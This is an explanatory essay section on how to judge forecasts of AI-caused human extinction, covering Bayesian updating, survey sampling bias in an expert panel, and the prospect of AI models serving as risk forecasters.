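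### Judging forecasts of something that has never happened

We can check a weather forecaster's 10% predictions by seeing whether it rained on about 10% of those days, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but isn't backed by data, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes such figures as made up. Forecasts also easily lose details when people repeat them. Shendruk, for example, changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

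Even waiting would do little to show which forecasts are right. Suppose you trust two experts equally, and one gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade while the other gives 1%. If the decade passes safely, the first expert had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second had given it 99%. By Bayes' rule, your trust should shift only from 50–50 to about 48–52 in favor of the second. Williams's estimate is easier to test, since three safe years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown would count considerably against it.

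A number can state a belief more clearly than a phrase such as "serious risk", although critics are right that these numbers are not measurements. Readers can see when one expert considers extinction a remote possibility and another considers it likely, and can ask them why. A survey's average is less informative when it hides such a disagreement. The confidence interval around an average is also easy to misread. For competition between developers, Saeri and colleagues give an interval of 12% to 21.6%, which covers the uncertainty in the panel's average but not the possibility that the whole panel is wrong.

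Panel members could be wrong in the same direction because they weren't a random sample. The researchers invited 826 people they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined by nominating themselves on a public form. People worried about AI are probably more willing to spend three rounds rating its dangers. Experts who read the same papers may also make the same mistakes, so 272 opinions provide less evidence than 272 independent ones would.

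AI forecasters might eventually help estimate how well safeguards would work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks several leading AI models every week for the probability of various catastrophes, including how it would change if AI advanced faster or slower. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to conditional ones. Whether a safeguard would prevent a catastrophe is a conditional question. The models may also share blind spots, and they would be estimating the danger from systems much like themselves.
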